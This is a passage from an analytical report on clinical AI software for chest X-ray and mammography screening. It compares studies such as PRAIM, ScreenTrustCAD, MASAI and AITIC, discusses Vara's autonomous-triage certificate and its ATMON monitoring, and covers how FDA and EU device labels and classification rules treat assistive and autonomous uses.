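Oxipit also sells ChestEye, which detects 75 conditions and shows their locations on a heat map, according to *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*. If ChestEye and ChestLink ran the same model, they would be an example of one algorithm in both an assistive and an autonomous role, but the studies of the two products don't establish that they do. A Finnish evaluation notes that Oxipit optimised ChestLink heavily for sensitivity, which could mean that the company trained a separate model or just chose a different threshold.

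The program in the second Danish study is a clearer example. It made 85 separate predictions about possible findings. To make a tool for clearing X-rays from these, the vendor rescaled them and used the highest as the probability that something needed attention. The study used the product outside its intended purpose, and no hospital acted on the results. Still, turning a list of findings into a decision about who reads the X-ray took only a little arithmetic.

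### What counts as normal

The two Danish studies used different criteria for which X-rays a program could clear. In 2023, the researchers counted an X-ray as normal only if it had no abnormalities, so even an old scar or a harmless anatomical variant made it abnormal. In 2024, they also let the program clear "unremarkable" X-rays, which could have minor findings from a predefined list. At a sensitivity of about 99%, the software could clear 28% of eligible X-rays in the first study and 47% in the second. The studies also used different programs, so the difference can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

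The Finnish evaluation shows how much the definition of an abnormal X-ray can affect a single program's measured accuracy. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu. The program cleared 1,701. The original radiologists had reported something abnormal in 156 of these, or 9.2%. Two of the researchers, both radiologists, reviewed these 156 and judged that 147 showed nothing significant. The remaining nine showed a slightly enlarged heart, a slight clouding of the lung or a little fluid around it. By this standard, only 0.5% of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, and the sensitivity was 99.8%.

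The second look was reasonable, since a healed rib fracture rarely explains a cough, but the researchers applied it only to X-rays that ChestLink had cleared. The X-rays it left for a radiologist must have included many more healed fractures and small scars, which still counted as correctly detected abnormalities. Reviewing only the cleared X-rays raises both the sensitivity and the specificity. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the software that sorted the original reports.

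Two larger British studies also found far fewer serious misses than disagreements. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a conference study in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays that clinicians had also reported as normal. Its results differed from the clinicians' reports in 426 cases, and the researchers considered 15 of those clinically significant.

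The other study, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), was prospective. It ran a different program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, silently for a year at five NHS sites, with no effect on patients. The program labelled 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the program disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

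| Study | X-rays cleared | Abnormal according to radiologists | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 1 critical (0.8%) |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 1,701 | 156 (9.2%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| AuntMinnie | About 10,000 | 426 (about 4%) | 15 (0.15%) |
| Storey and colleagues | 12,422 | About 6%, including labelling errors | 31 (0.25%) |

Storey and colleagues divide 31 significant misses by all 63,083 X-rays to get a miss rate of 0.05%. For a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared, the relevant rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. The researchers also suggest that hospitals could use the software to move normal X-rays down the queue. The 31 patients would then be diagnosed late, when otherwise they might not be diagnosed at all.

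Experts can reasonably disagree about which findings are significant, and significance also depends on the patient. Nash and colleagues point out that an X-ray that is normal for an old person with chronic lung disease might not be normal for a healthy young one, and that after an operation the question is whether the changes are expected. They want professional bodies or regulators to settle a definition before hospitals start clearing X-rays, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used. Even with an agreed definition, a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan despite a normal X-ray, and a program that receives only the image can't recommend one.

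### What to do when there is no answer

Some X-rays will be blurred, cut off at the edge or taken from an angle that the software can't analyse. ChestLink reports only back-to-front X-rays of standing adults. The clinic has to decide in advance what happens to the others. Suppose the hospital in the first row of the earlier table receives 300 additional X-rays that its software can't process, and 120 of them are abnormal.

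| Default | What it costs | Abnormal X-rays that go unread |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to a reader | 300 readings | 0 |
| Refer the patient | 300 appointments or CT scans | Up to 120, but a specialist sees the patient |
| Repeat the X-ray | 300 repeat X-rays, and another default for those that fail again | Depends on the second result |
| Report normal | Nothing at first | 120 |

Reporting these X-rays as normal would raise the number of missed abnormalities from 40 to 160, even though the software's published sensitivity would stay the same. For a hospital with radiologists, deferring to a reader is clearly the best of the four options. A family practice that screens for diabetic eye disease has no reader, so it refers the patient instead. Repeating the test helps when the first image was blurred or badly positioned, but not when the image is sharp and the shadow on it is ambiguous. Repeating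 an X-ray also exposes the patient to a little more radiation.

In a badly designed workflow, unreadable images can accidentally be reported as normal. If radiologists see only the X-rays that the software has flagged, and the server fails overnight, an X-ray that the software never analysed looks the same as one that it cleared. A safer design keeps every X-ray in the queue until the software has cleared it, so a failure gives radiologists more X-rays to read without causing more missed findings.

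Published results usually leave these images out. Keski-Filppula and colleagues began with 10,000 X-rays and excluded 421, some for poor quality and others because they showed children or were taken from the wrong angle. The second Danish study excluded X-rays for which the program produced an error. Such exclusions are sensible for measuring how well the software reads usable images, but a hospital estimating how much work the software will save has to count the excluded images among those radiologists still read.

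The family doctor can also act as a fallback. Keski-Filppula and colleagues and Nash and colleagues both envisage that the clinician who requested the X-ray could ask for a radiologist's opinion after the software has cleared it. This makes good use of what the clinician knows about the patient, such as the smoker's weight loss. But it relies on the clinician suspecting a problem despite a normal report, so it will catch few abnormalities in patients with mild symptoms.

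### Tuberculosis screening

In tuberculosis screening, chest X-ray software often works without a human reader. Many countries where the disease is common have few radiologists. A mobile team X-rays people in a village or a prison, and the software scores each image for how likely tuberculosis is. People whose score is above a set threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, and the others go home.

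The World Health Organization accepted this practice in its 2021 guidelines on tuberculosis screening. In a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, it allowed programmes to use software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both screening and "triage", which here means choosing which people with symptoms should have the laboratory test. This differs from all three arrangements described above because there is no radiologist's queue to reorder or shorten.

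The use is autonomous both above and below the threshold. The sputum test corrects most false alarms within days, but a missed case goes uncorrected until the person becomes ill enough to seek help or the team returns. In the meantime, that person may infect others.

The manufacturer's threshold may not suit every programme. Scars from an earlier infection can raise the score, so the same threshold may send far more healthy people for testing where many have had the disease before. Programmes therefore choose their own thresholds, and the number of tests they can afford is a major factor.

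In a hypothetical example, 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, and a programme can screen up to 10,000 people but pay for only 1,100 sputum tests. At a low threshold (90% sensitivity, 75% specificity), the software sends about a quarter of people for testing, so the programme runs out of tests after screening about 4,300 people and finds 39 cases. At a higher threshold (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), it can screen all 10,000 people with 1,070 tests and finds 80 cases. The less sensitive setting finds about twice as many cases, although it sends 20 people with the disease home without a sputum test.

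## One mammography system in several reading roles

Breast screening programmes that have two radiologists read every exam can hand part of the reading to software. Vara now offers its mammography system for three roles. Only one involves giving some women an all-clear without a radiologist having seen their images.

### Double reading and consensus

A German screening exam consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. Two radiologists read the images independently, and if neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets an all-clear. If either does, the two readers discuss the exam with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and together they decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

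The second reader is meant to catch cancers the first overlooks, and the discussion removes false alarms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, give figures for a Stockholm hospital with a similar routine. At least one of the two radiologists flagged 4,104 of 55,581 exams. In the consensus discussion, radiologists dismissed 60% of the flagged exams and recalled 1,629 women, of whom 250 had cancer.

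Software can enter this routine at several points:

| Role of the software | Who reads an exam that the software considers normal | What the software's output settles | Unreviewed share for the all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support during reading | Two radiologists | Nothing by itself | 0% |
| Extra reader after double reading | Two radiologists | Whether an exam that both considered normal gets another look | 0% |
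| Independent second reader | One radiologist | Whether an exam that the radiologist considered normal goes to consensus | 0% |
| Choosing the number of readers | One radiologist | How many radiologists read the exam | 0% |
| Reporting clearly normal exams | Nobody | The all-clear for these exams | The share of exams labelled clearly normal |

The unreviewed shares of zero assume that the radiologists' reviews are genuine, and they apply only to the decision to give the all-clear. When software chooses how many readers each mammogram gets, nobody reviews that choice, so its unreviewed share is 100%, as in the invented screening programme.

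Software used as an independent second reader is a mixed case, because a radiologist also reads every exam but can't stop the software's flag from sending an exam to a consensus discussion. In Stockholm the software flagged 5.7% of exams, so the unreviewed share for the decision to hold a discussion would be at most 5.7%. This can do little harm, since two radiologists review the exam in the discussion.

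### Support during reading: PRAIM

Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's software sorted the exams into three groups. It tagged those with very low scores as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before they opened the images. For exams with very high scores, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged such an exam unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net appeared and marked the suspicious area. The software showed no tag or alert for the remaining exams.

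With the safety net, radiologists commit to a reading before they see the software's result, but with the normal tag they see the result first. The tag therefore carries the greater risk of automation bias.

After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. Two to three years of follow-up will make it clearer whether finding them early helps the women.

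The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of the women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count these 204 cancers as ones the programme would otherwise have missed, although the other radiologist may have flagged some of them anyway.

PRAIM was an observational study, not a randomised trial. For each exam, each of the two radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and the exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used Vara's. In 59% of the AI-supported exams, only one did. Some radiologists worked through the normal-tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to the other program for the harder ones. They did this because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one program didn't display well in another at the consensus conference.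 This put more of the cancers into the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it and tested the correction in many ways, but an observational study can't exclude every such bias.

It is harder to establish whether radiologists really reviewed the normal-tagged exams. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on exams without a tag. According to an earlier description by Vara, the software prepares a complete report for such exams, which the radiologist only has to confirm. Normal mammograms are quick to read, so 16 seconds could still be a real review, but the study's figures provide weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less attentive. In the AI-supported group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged exams, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where the readers did not use Vara's viewer, they found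 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the difference. If the tag did cause it, readers who used the software missed some cancers they would have found without it, even though the programme found more cancers overall.

A smaller change is to keep double reading and have the software check the exams afterwards, referring some for an additional review. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. The added check found more cancers than double reading alone. However, it saves no reading time, and screening programmes want software mainly because radiologists are in short supply.

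### Replacing the second reader: ScreenTrustCAD

The Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, examined a role that does save time. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and a program from the Korean company Lunit each read every exam independently. If any of the three flagged an exam, it went to a consensus discussion. Dembrower and colleagues could then calculate what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

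| Readers | Exams flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Exams that no radiologist would have read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 0 |
| One radiologist and the software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 0 |
| The software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 52,419 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 0 |

One radiologist and the software together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologist and software flagged more exams, but the discussion of flagged exams removed the extra false alarms. For every 100,000 women screened, replacing the second radiologist with the software would mean 100,000 fewer radiologist readings and about 1,560 more discussions.

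The software alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. If it read alone, the unreviewed share for the all-clear would be 94%. But no one got an all-clear this way, because both radiologists read every exam during the study.

The figures for the software alone also depend on the radiologists, because the participants who discussed a flagged exam knew who had flagged it. They recalled a smaller proportion of the women flagged by the software than is usual after human reading. Dembrower and colleagues think the participants were reluctant to recall a woman whom two colleagues had considered healthy. If so, the study underestimates the software. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later paper, reports that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the software had flagged them than if a radiologist had. If only one radiologist,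 or none, had read the exams, the participants would have had fewer opinions to weigh and might have decided differently.

In 2023, the Karolinska Institute replaced one of the two radiologists in its double reading with the same software, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*. The ScreenTrustCAD study had excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. A programme that follows this exclusion would therefore need to keep a second radiologist for women with implants and use the software as a reader for only some exams.

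### Choosing between one and two readers: MASAI

MASAI is the strongest study of software in breast screening so far because it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two reading arrangements and then tracked who developed cancer. In the AI group, the software scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every exam without software.

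The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. An interval cancer may be one that the readers missed, or one that grew quickly after the exam. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

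| | With software | Double reading without software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could exclude an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly met that criterion. Sensitivity was clearly better. Radiologists' readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog.

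In this trial, the software chose the number of readers and also, according to Lund University, marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Removing a second reader is unlikely to have raised sensitivity by itself, so the marks probably account for much of the gain. A programme that used the software only to allocate readers would probably not get the same result.

We also can't tell from MASAI what would happen if the single reader were removed. We would need to know how many cancers this reader found in exams with low scores, and we can't work that out from the overall sensitivity. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ScienceBlog that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

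### Exams that no radiologist reads: AITIC

The Spanish trial AITIC comes closest to testing that step. It used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, in Córdoba's screening programme. The programme had earlier used AI to support double reading, in a year-long evaluation reported in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023). One of its authors worked for ScreenPoint, so the software was presumably Transpara then too.

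*Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the trial's registration by the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba, describes a plan for radiologists to read only exams with a score above 7, which the researchers hoped would cut the workload by more than half. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) summarises the results for 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, the software would have cleared 63.6% of the exams, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary double reading, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

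Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes a tool that removes the need for double reading of low-risk exams. In the trial, however, every exam also went through ordinary double reading. The AI strategy would have left 63.6% of exams unreviewed, but none of the participants' exams actually went unreviewed. This design protected the women and let the researchers count the cancers that the software would have cleared, though it couldn't reveal cancers that both the AI strategy and double reading missed.

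ScreenPoint reports 11 cancers missed by the AI strategy and 54 missed by ordinary reading. That difference of 43 doesn't fit the detection rates, which imply that the AI strategy found about 30 more cancers. Perhaps the 11 are only the cancers in exams that the software cleared, and the radiologists who used the software missed others. Either way, ordinary double reading found no more than 11 cancers among roughly 19,900 cleared exams, or about one in 1,800. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer, so a single reader might well have missed it.

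The higher detection rate must come from the exams that radiologists read with the software's help, because leaving an exam unread cannot find a cancer. A programme could get the same gain while still reading every exam. The argument for leaving some unread is that it saves nearly two-thirds of the reading and misses at most 11 cancers in 31,301 women.

Detection and recall both rose in the 17,333 exams that used ordinary mammograms, but neither changed significantly in those that used tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional view of the breast.

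ScreenPoint adds that its product is certified only to help physicians while they read images. A clinic that copied the AITIC strategy would be using the product outside its intended purpose.

### Vara's certificate for autonomous triage

Until September 2026, no company had European certification for breast screening software in this last role. On 2 September, Vara (2026) announced that it had received a CE mark for what it calls autonomous triage. A medical device needs this mark for sale in the EU. If the software classifies an exam as clearly normal, it may report the exam without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. The certificate covers organised screening, not women who see a doctor because of a lump or other symptom.

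Vara had been certified for another role less than a year earlier. In October 2025, Vara (2025) announced a certificate for independent second reading, in both screening and diagnostic work. The company now offers three modes:

- In decision support, as in PRAIM, radiologists read every exam and the software adds its tags and alerts.
- In independent second reading, the software takes the place of one of the two radiologists.
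- In autonomous triage, the software reports the clearly normal exams alone.

If a clinic moved from decision support to autonomous triage and its software labelled as many exams normal as in PRAIM, the share of all-clear results issued without human review would rise from zero to about 57%. The clinic would have to change who reads which exams, but the women would have the same X-rays and get the same kind of letter.

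The rule for the other exams requires "at least one radiologist", whereas two radiologists read them in AITIC. A programme could therefore clear over half of its exams without a reader and have one radiologist read the rest, which would cut readings by nearly 80%. None of the four studies tested that combination.

European programmes may now buy the product for autonomous triage, but none has to. Germany's binding national guideline is based on two readers, so it would presumably have to change before programmes there could use the product this way. Vara doesn't expect programmes to switch immediately, and says the certificate gives screening guideline writers an actual product to consider.

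### Returning a site to full reading: ATMON

Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON sets an operating threshold for each site. It also tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the health of the computer system, daily signs of performance, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

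This is an unusually clear example of autonomy depending on workflow. A site could have an unreviewed share of 57% on Monday and zero on Tuesday, while the program analyses images exactly as before. The clinic also doesn't control the workflow alone. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describes ATMON as "run by us" and explains that the company adjusts the thresholds and reports its findings and decisions to customers in review sessions. A clinic that accepts this arrangement lets its supplier influence how many women get an all-clear without a radiologist. It also needs enough radiologists on call to resume full reading at short notice, which may be difficult if it adopted the software because it had too few.

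ATMON compares the software's output with the site's performance, so it may show that the software has become less reliable, but it can't identify which woman has a missed cancer. Monitoring of this kind therefore can't "ensure that the AI always returns an accurate reading", which is the purpose Ofonagoro (2026) gives for the system in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act will require, but under the definitions used here, it supervises an autonomous use and does not review individual exams.

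Even a substantial rise in missed cancers would be hard to detect at one site. The typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year. The software would clear about 13,600 of their exams, in which radiologists would have found three cancers at the rate in PRAIM's comparison group. Suppose a new X-ray machine makes the software miss nine cancers instead of three. The site finds roughly 150 cancers a year, and that number typically varies by about 12 in either direction by chance, so losing six more would not stand out. A radiologist who read a random tenth of the cleared exams would find about one of the nine missed cancers a year.

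ATMON therefore has to rely mainly on indirect signs, such as new equipment or an unusual pattern of scores. These appear quickly, whereas a missed cancer may take two years to be discovered.

Vara can also combine data from many sites. It says its customers screen more than 250,000 women a month. As long as most of these customers still have radiologists read every exam, the company can count the cancers radiologists find in exams its software would have cleared. That would be a good check on the software in general, though it might not reveal a fault in one clinic's machine. It would also become less informative as more programmes stopped having radiologists read these exams.

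### Whether PRAIM supports the certificate

Vara says that PRAIM provided "an important evidence base" for the new certificate. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that the study tested double reading with AI support, not autonomous triage, and that the radiologists chose when to use the software. It adds that Vara has not named the notified body that assessed the product. Vara paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Vara's co-founder Stefan Bunk co-wrote it.

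The objection is correct about what PRAIM tested. The software could alert radiologists but couldn't send an exam to consensus if they disagreed, so it was never an independent reader. The objection also applies to the 2025 certificate, since Vara credited PRAIM with making approval for independent second reading possible. PRAIM, a study of decision support, has thus helped Vara win certificates for two other roles.

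Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, had explained the company's position before this criticism appeared, in a post on the day of the announcement. He argued that the algorithms' accuracy had not been the main obstacle to autonomous reading. Several programs had already done well in prospective studies. Muff thought the industry lacked a way to notice when a program's performance changes outside a study, and a way to build continuous human oversight into the product.

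There is good evidence that performance does change. In ScreenTrustCAD, the researchers used older exams to set a threshold at which the software and one radiologist were expected to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The gain in practice was larger, and Dembrower and colleagues concluded that a programme may need to recalibrate repeatedly, since a future error might reduce detection instead. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's software in the British health service. The software did well on 115,973 older mammograms, but when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without affecting care, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed adjusting.

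Monitoring is therefore necessary, but it doesn't resolve the objection. It can show that the software still performs as it did in a study. If the study didn't measure how a programme performs when nobody reads the clearly normal exams, stable performance doesn't show that leaving those exams unread is safe.

Beyond its main result, PRAIM provides evidence about how many cancers would be missed if the software cleared exams without a radiologist. The software tagged 262,055 exams as normal. Radiologists read all of them and found 45 cancers, or about one in 5,800 exams. The comparison group is probably the better guide to how many would be missed, since its readers were less exposed to the tag. In that group, the normal-tagged exams contained 2% of all the cancers found.

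Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which nobody reads the exams tagged normal. Detection was 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, almost the same as in the main analysis, and the recall rate was 15% lower. They planned this analysis only after the study and call the scenario fictitious. They assumed that two radiologists would read the remaining exams exactly as they did in PRAIM.

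Vara updated its software ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying models three times. It described the version certified in 2025 as new. PRAIM used only two-dimensional images. Vara's products are now also certified for tomosynthesis, where the results might differ, as they did in Córdoba.

### What evidence from one role shows about another

Evidence about the software alone transfers best between roles. If radiologists have read many exams that a program labelled normal, the cancers they found in those exams give a fair estimate of how many cancers the program would miss in any role. The estimate holds as long as the software version, threshold, equipment and women screened are similar. It may be somewhat low if the radiologists could see the label.

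Results for software and radiologists together transfer much less well. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier retrospective study of Vara's software in which the program alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, slightly below the average radiologist's 87.2%. In a simulation where the program handled the exams with its clearest scores and radiologists read the rest, sensitivity was 89.8%. Dividing the exams this way raised sensitivity above that of either reading alone because the program and the radiologists made errors on different exams.

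Radiologists also read differently when the software changes what is in their worklist. In PRAIM's AI-supported group, radiologists found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. If nobody had read the normal-tagged exams, the remaining exams would have included about 16 cancers per 1,000. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a much more extreme version of this change. Three radiologists read 758 old screening exams, half of them from women with cancer, without knowing the proportion.

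| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without software | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with software | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers became quicker to suspect cancer as they gradually noticed how common it was, and that seeing the software's results then moved them back towards the software's threshold, which the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening. The readers changed a suspicious reading to a normal one 168 times and did the opposite only 6 times. With the software, they found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it.

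The size of these effects can't be applied to real screening, because half of the women in the experiment had cancer, no patient's care depended on the answers, and the readers lacked the earlier images that the original radiologists could consult. But their direction is a reason to doubt that radiologists would read a shortened worklist exactly as they read a full one. They might find more cancers but also recall more healthy women.

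AITIC provides some support for this. PRAIM's model predicted 15% fewer recalls if nobody read the clearly normal exams, whereas the AI strategy in AITIC, in Córdoba, led to 15% more. The programmes, thresholds and countries differed, so the shortened worklist may not explain the difference. Still, a programme that planned for the fall in recalls PRAIM predicted could end up with far more than it expected.

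A randomised trial of unread exams, the obvious next step, would have difficulty measuring the most important harm, a rise in interval cancers. In PRAIM's comparison group, radiologists found 0.12 cancers per 1,000 women in exams that the software had tagged as normal. If such exams went unread and all of those cancers later appeared as interval cancers, the interval cancer rate in a programme like MASAI's would rise by about 7%. MASAI, with 106,000 women, could only just exclude a rise of 20%.

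Paired studies like AITIC can count these cancers directly because radiologists read every exam, but they can't compare interval cancers between the two arrangements, since each woman benefits from both. A programme that wants to stop reading clearly normal exams will probably have to combine the two kinds of evidence and then follow the women it has cleared for at least two years.

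## Intended purpose and device labels

Vara's software is certified to report some mammograms without anyone reading them, while ScreenPoint's is certified only to help physicians as they read. The two programs perform much the same image analysis, but the companies declared different intended purposes. The intended purpose, called intended use in American law, is the use that the manufacturer declares and the regulator assesses. It covers who uses the software, on which patients, in what setting and what the output is for, and often what a person must still review. A device's label, which in this sense includes the instructions for use, therefore describes a workflow as well as a product. The hospital decides whether to follow the workflow the manufacturer describes.

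### What a label specifies

In the United States, a device's intended use is its general purpose, and its indications for use also specify the disease and the patients. Most imaging software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A product with a different intended use can't be equivalent. The table compares three American labels.

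| | Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage | IDx-DR | AutoPap as primary screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Specialists qualified to interpret chest X-rays | Health care providers, who need not be eye specialists | Trained laboratory staff under a qualified supervisor |
| Cases | Frontal chest X-rays | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Pap smears that the laboratory doesn't consider high-risk |
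| Role of the output | Flags an image for early reading | Refer the patient or test again later | Releases some slides and selects others for a second look |
| Human review | Every image, in the usual queue | Nobody has to examine the photographs before the next step | None for up to 25% of successfully processed slides |

Lunit's label describes an assistive use, and the clearance reproduced by Innolitics adds that nobody should base clinical decisions on the flags alone. IDx-DR's label describes an autonomous use. AutoPap's label describes a mixture of the two and caps the share of slides that go unreviewed, so a laboratory can check its compliance by counting slides.

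The label also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. For CADx software that characterises suspected cancers, the eCFR rule requires tests showing that readers perform better with the device when they follow its instructions. The label must describe the intended reading protocol. For CADt software, the rule reproduced on FindLaw requires the manufacturer to show effective triage, for example that clinicians review urgent images sooner. The software notifies a designated list of clinicians and works in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases".

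A hospital that used CADt flags to decide which X-rays to read would therefore be using evidence about speed to justify a decision about safety. It would have some relevant evidence, since both rules also require tests of the software's standalone accuracy. But the FDA would not have judged whether that accuracy is good enough for images that no one reads.

### Decision support outside device regulation

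In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance whose current version dates from 29 January, interprets the four criteria that such software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace or a genetic sequence.
2. It works with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record or in the medical literature, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's report.
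3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion comes close to the definition of review used here, but software that analyses X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs or pictures of moles fails the first criterion, however carefully a clinician checks its output. In one example from the guidance, a program takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist then revises and finalises. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such a program. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device that the agency will oversee. The radiologist finalises the text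 in both cases, so the different treatment in these examples depends on the type of input rather than the workflow.

For software that works from records, review matters more. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs and how they developed and validated it. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data. The guidance describes a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report and fails this test. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Its users have plenty of time to think, but they can't check its reasoning because they can't find out exactly which information it considered or which variables influenced the suggestion.

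Urgency can also prevent independent review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from ordinary record data can fall outside device requirements, while one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion. The agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, together with the level of automation.

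The fourth criterion still differs from review as defined here because it concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to make possible. If a clinician has a full explanation and ample time but accepts every recommendation unread, the software remains outside device regulation even though its use has become autonomous.

### AutoPap's two labels

The FDA's treatment of AutoPap, a cervical slide reader, shows how much can depend on a change of intended use. The agency's record for the first version, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, dates the application to 24 February 1995 and the approval to 29 September. The FDA placed the machine in Class III, its highest-risk category, even though laboratories would use it only for quality control.

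In September 1996, the FDA's advisers recommended against AutoPap for primary screening and asked for prospective studies comparing it with conventional review by cytologists, Citeline reported. In a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than current practice, according to Oncology NEWS International.

The FDA kept the 25% cap on unreviewed slides when it later allowed AutoPap to screen slides prepared by a different method, according to the approval text copied by PubAnnotation.

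The FDA's file describes a competing product, the ThinPrep Imaging System, as a device to "assist in primary cervical cancer screening" by finding the parts of a slide that deserve attention. Both machines examine slides before a person does, but only AutoPap's label allows a laboratory to report some slides without human review.

If a laboratory had used the 1995 AutoPap in 1996 to release slides that nobody had screened, it would have put it to the use that the FDA's advisers had just rejected. The machine would have worked the same way as in a laboratory that followed the label.

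### Rule 11 and the harm of a wrong decision

The European Union sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can usually certify Class I products themselves, while the higher classes need an outside assessor and increasingly thorough checks. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, the class of software that informs diagnosis or treatment depends on the harm that a decision based on it could cause. The software is Class III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration in health, Class IIb if it could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and Class IIa otherwise.

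Rule 11 classifies diagnostic software by how much harm the resulting decision could cause, because the software rarely injures anyone directly. It harms a patient when someone acts, or fails to act, because of a wrong result. Read literally, the rule applies the same way whether or not a clinician reviews that result first. A missed melanoma can kill, so a program that helps a dermatologist assess moles would be in Class III, as would one that discharges patients by itself.

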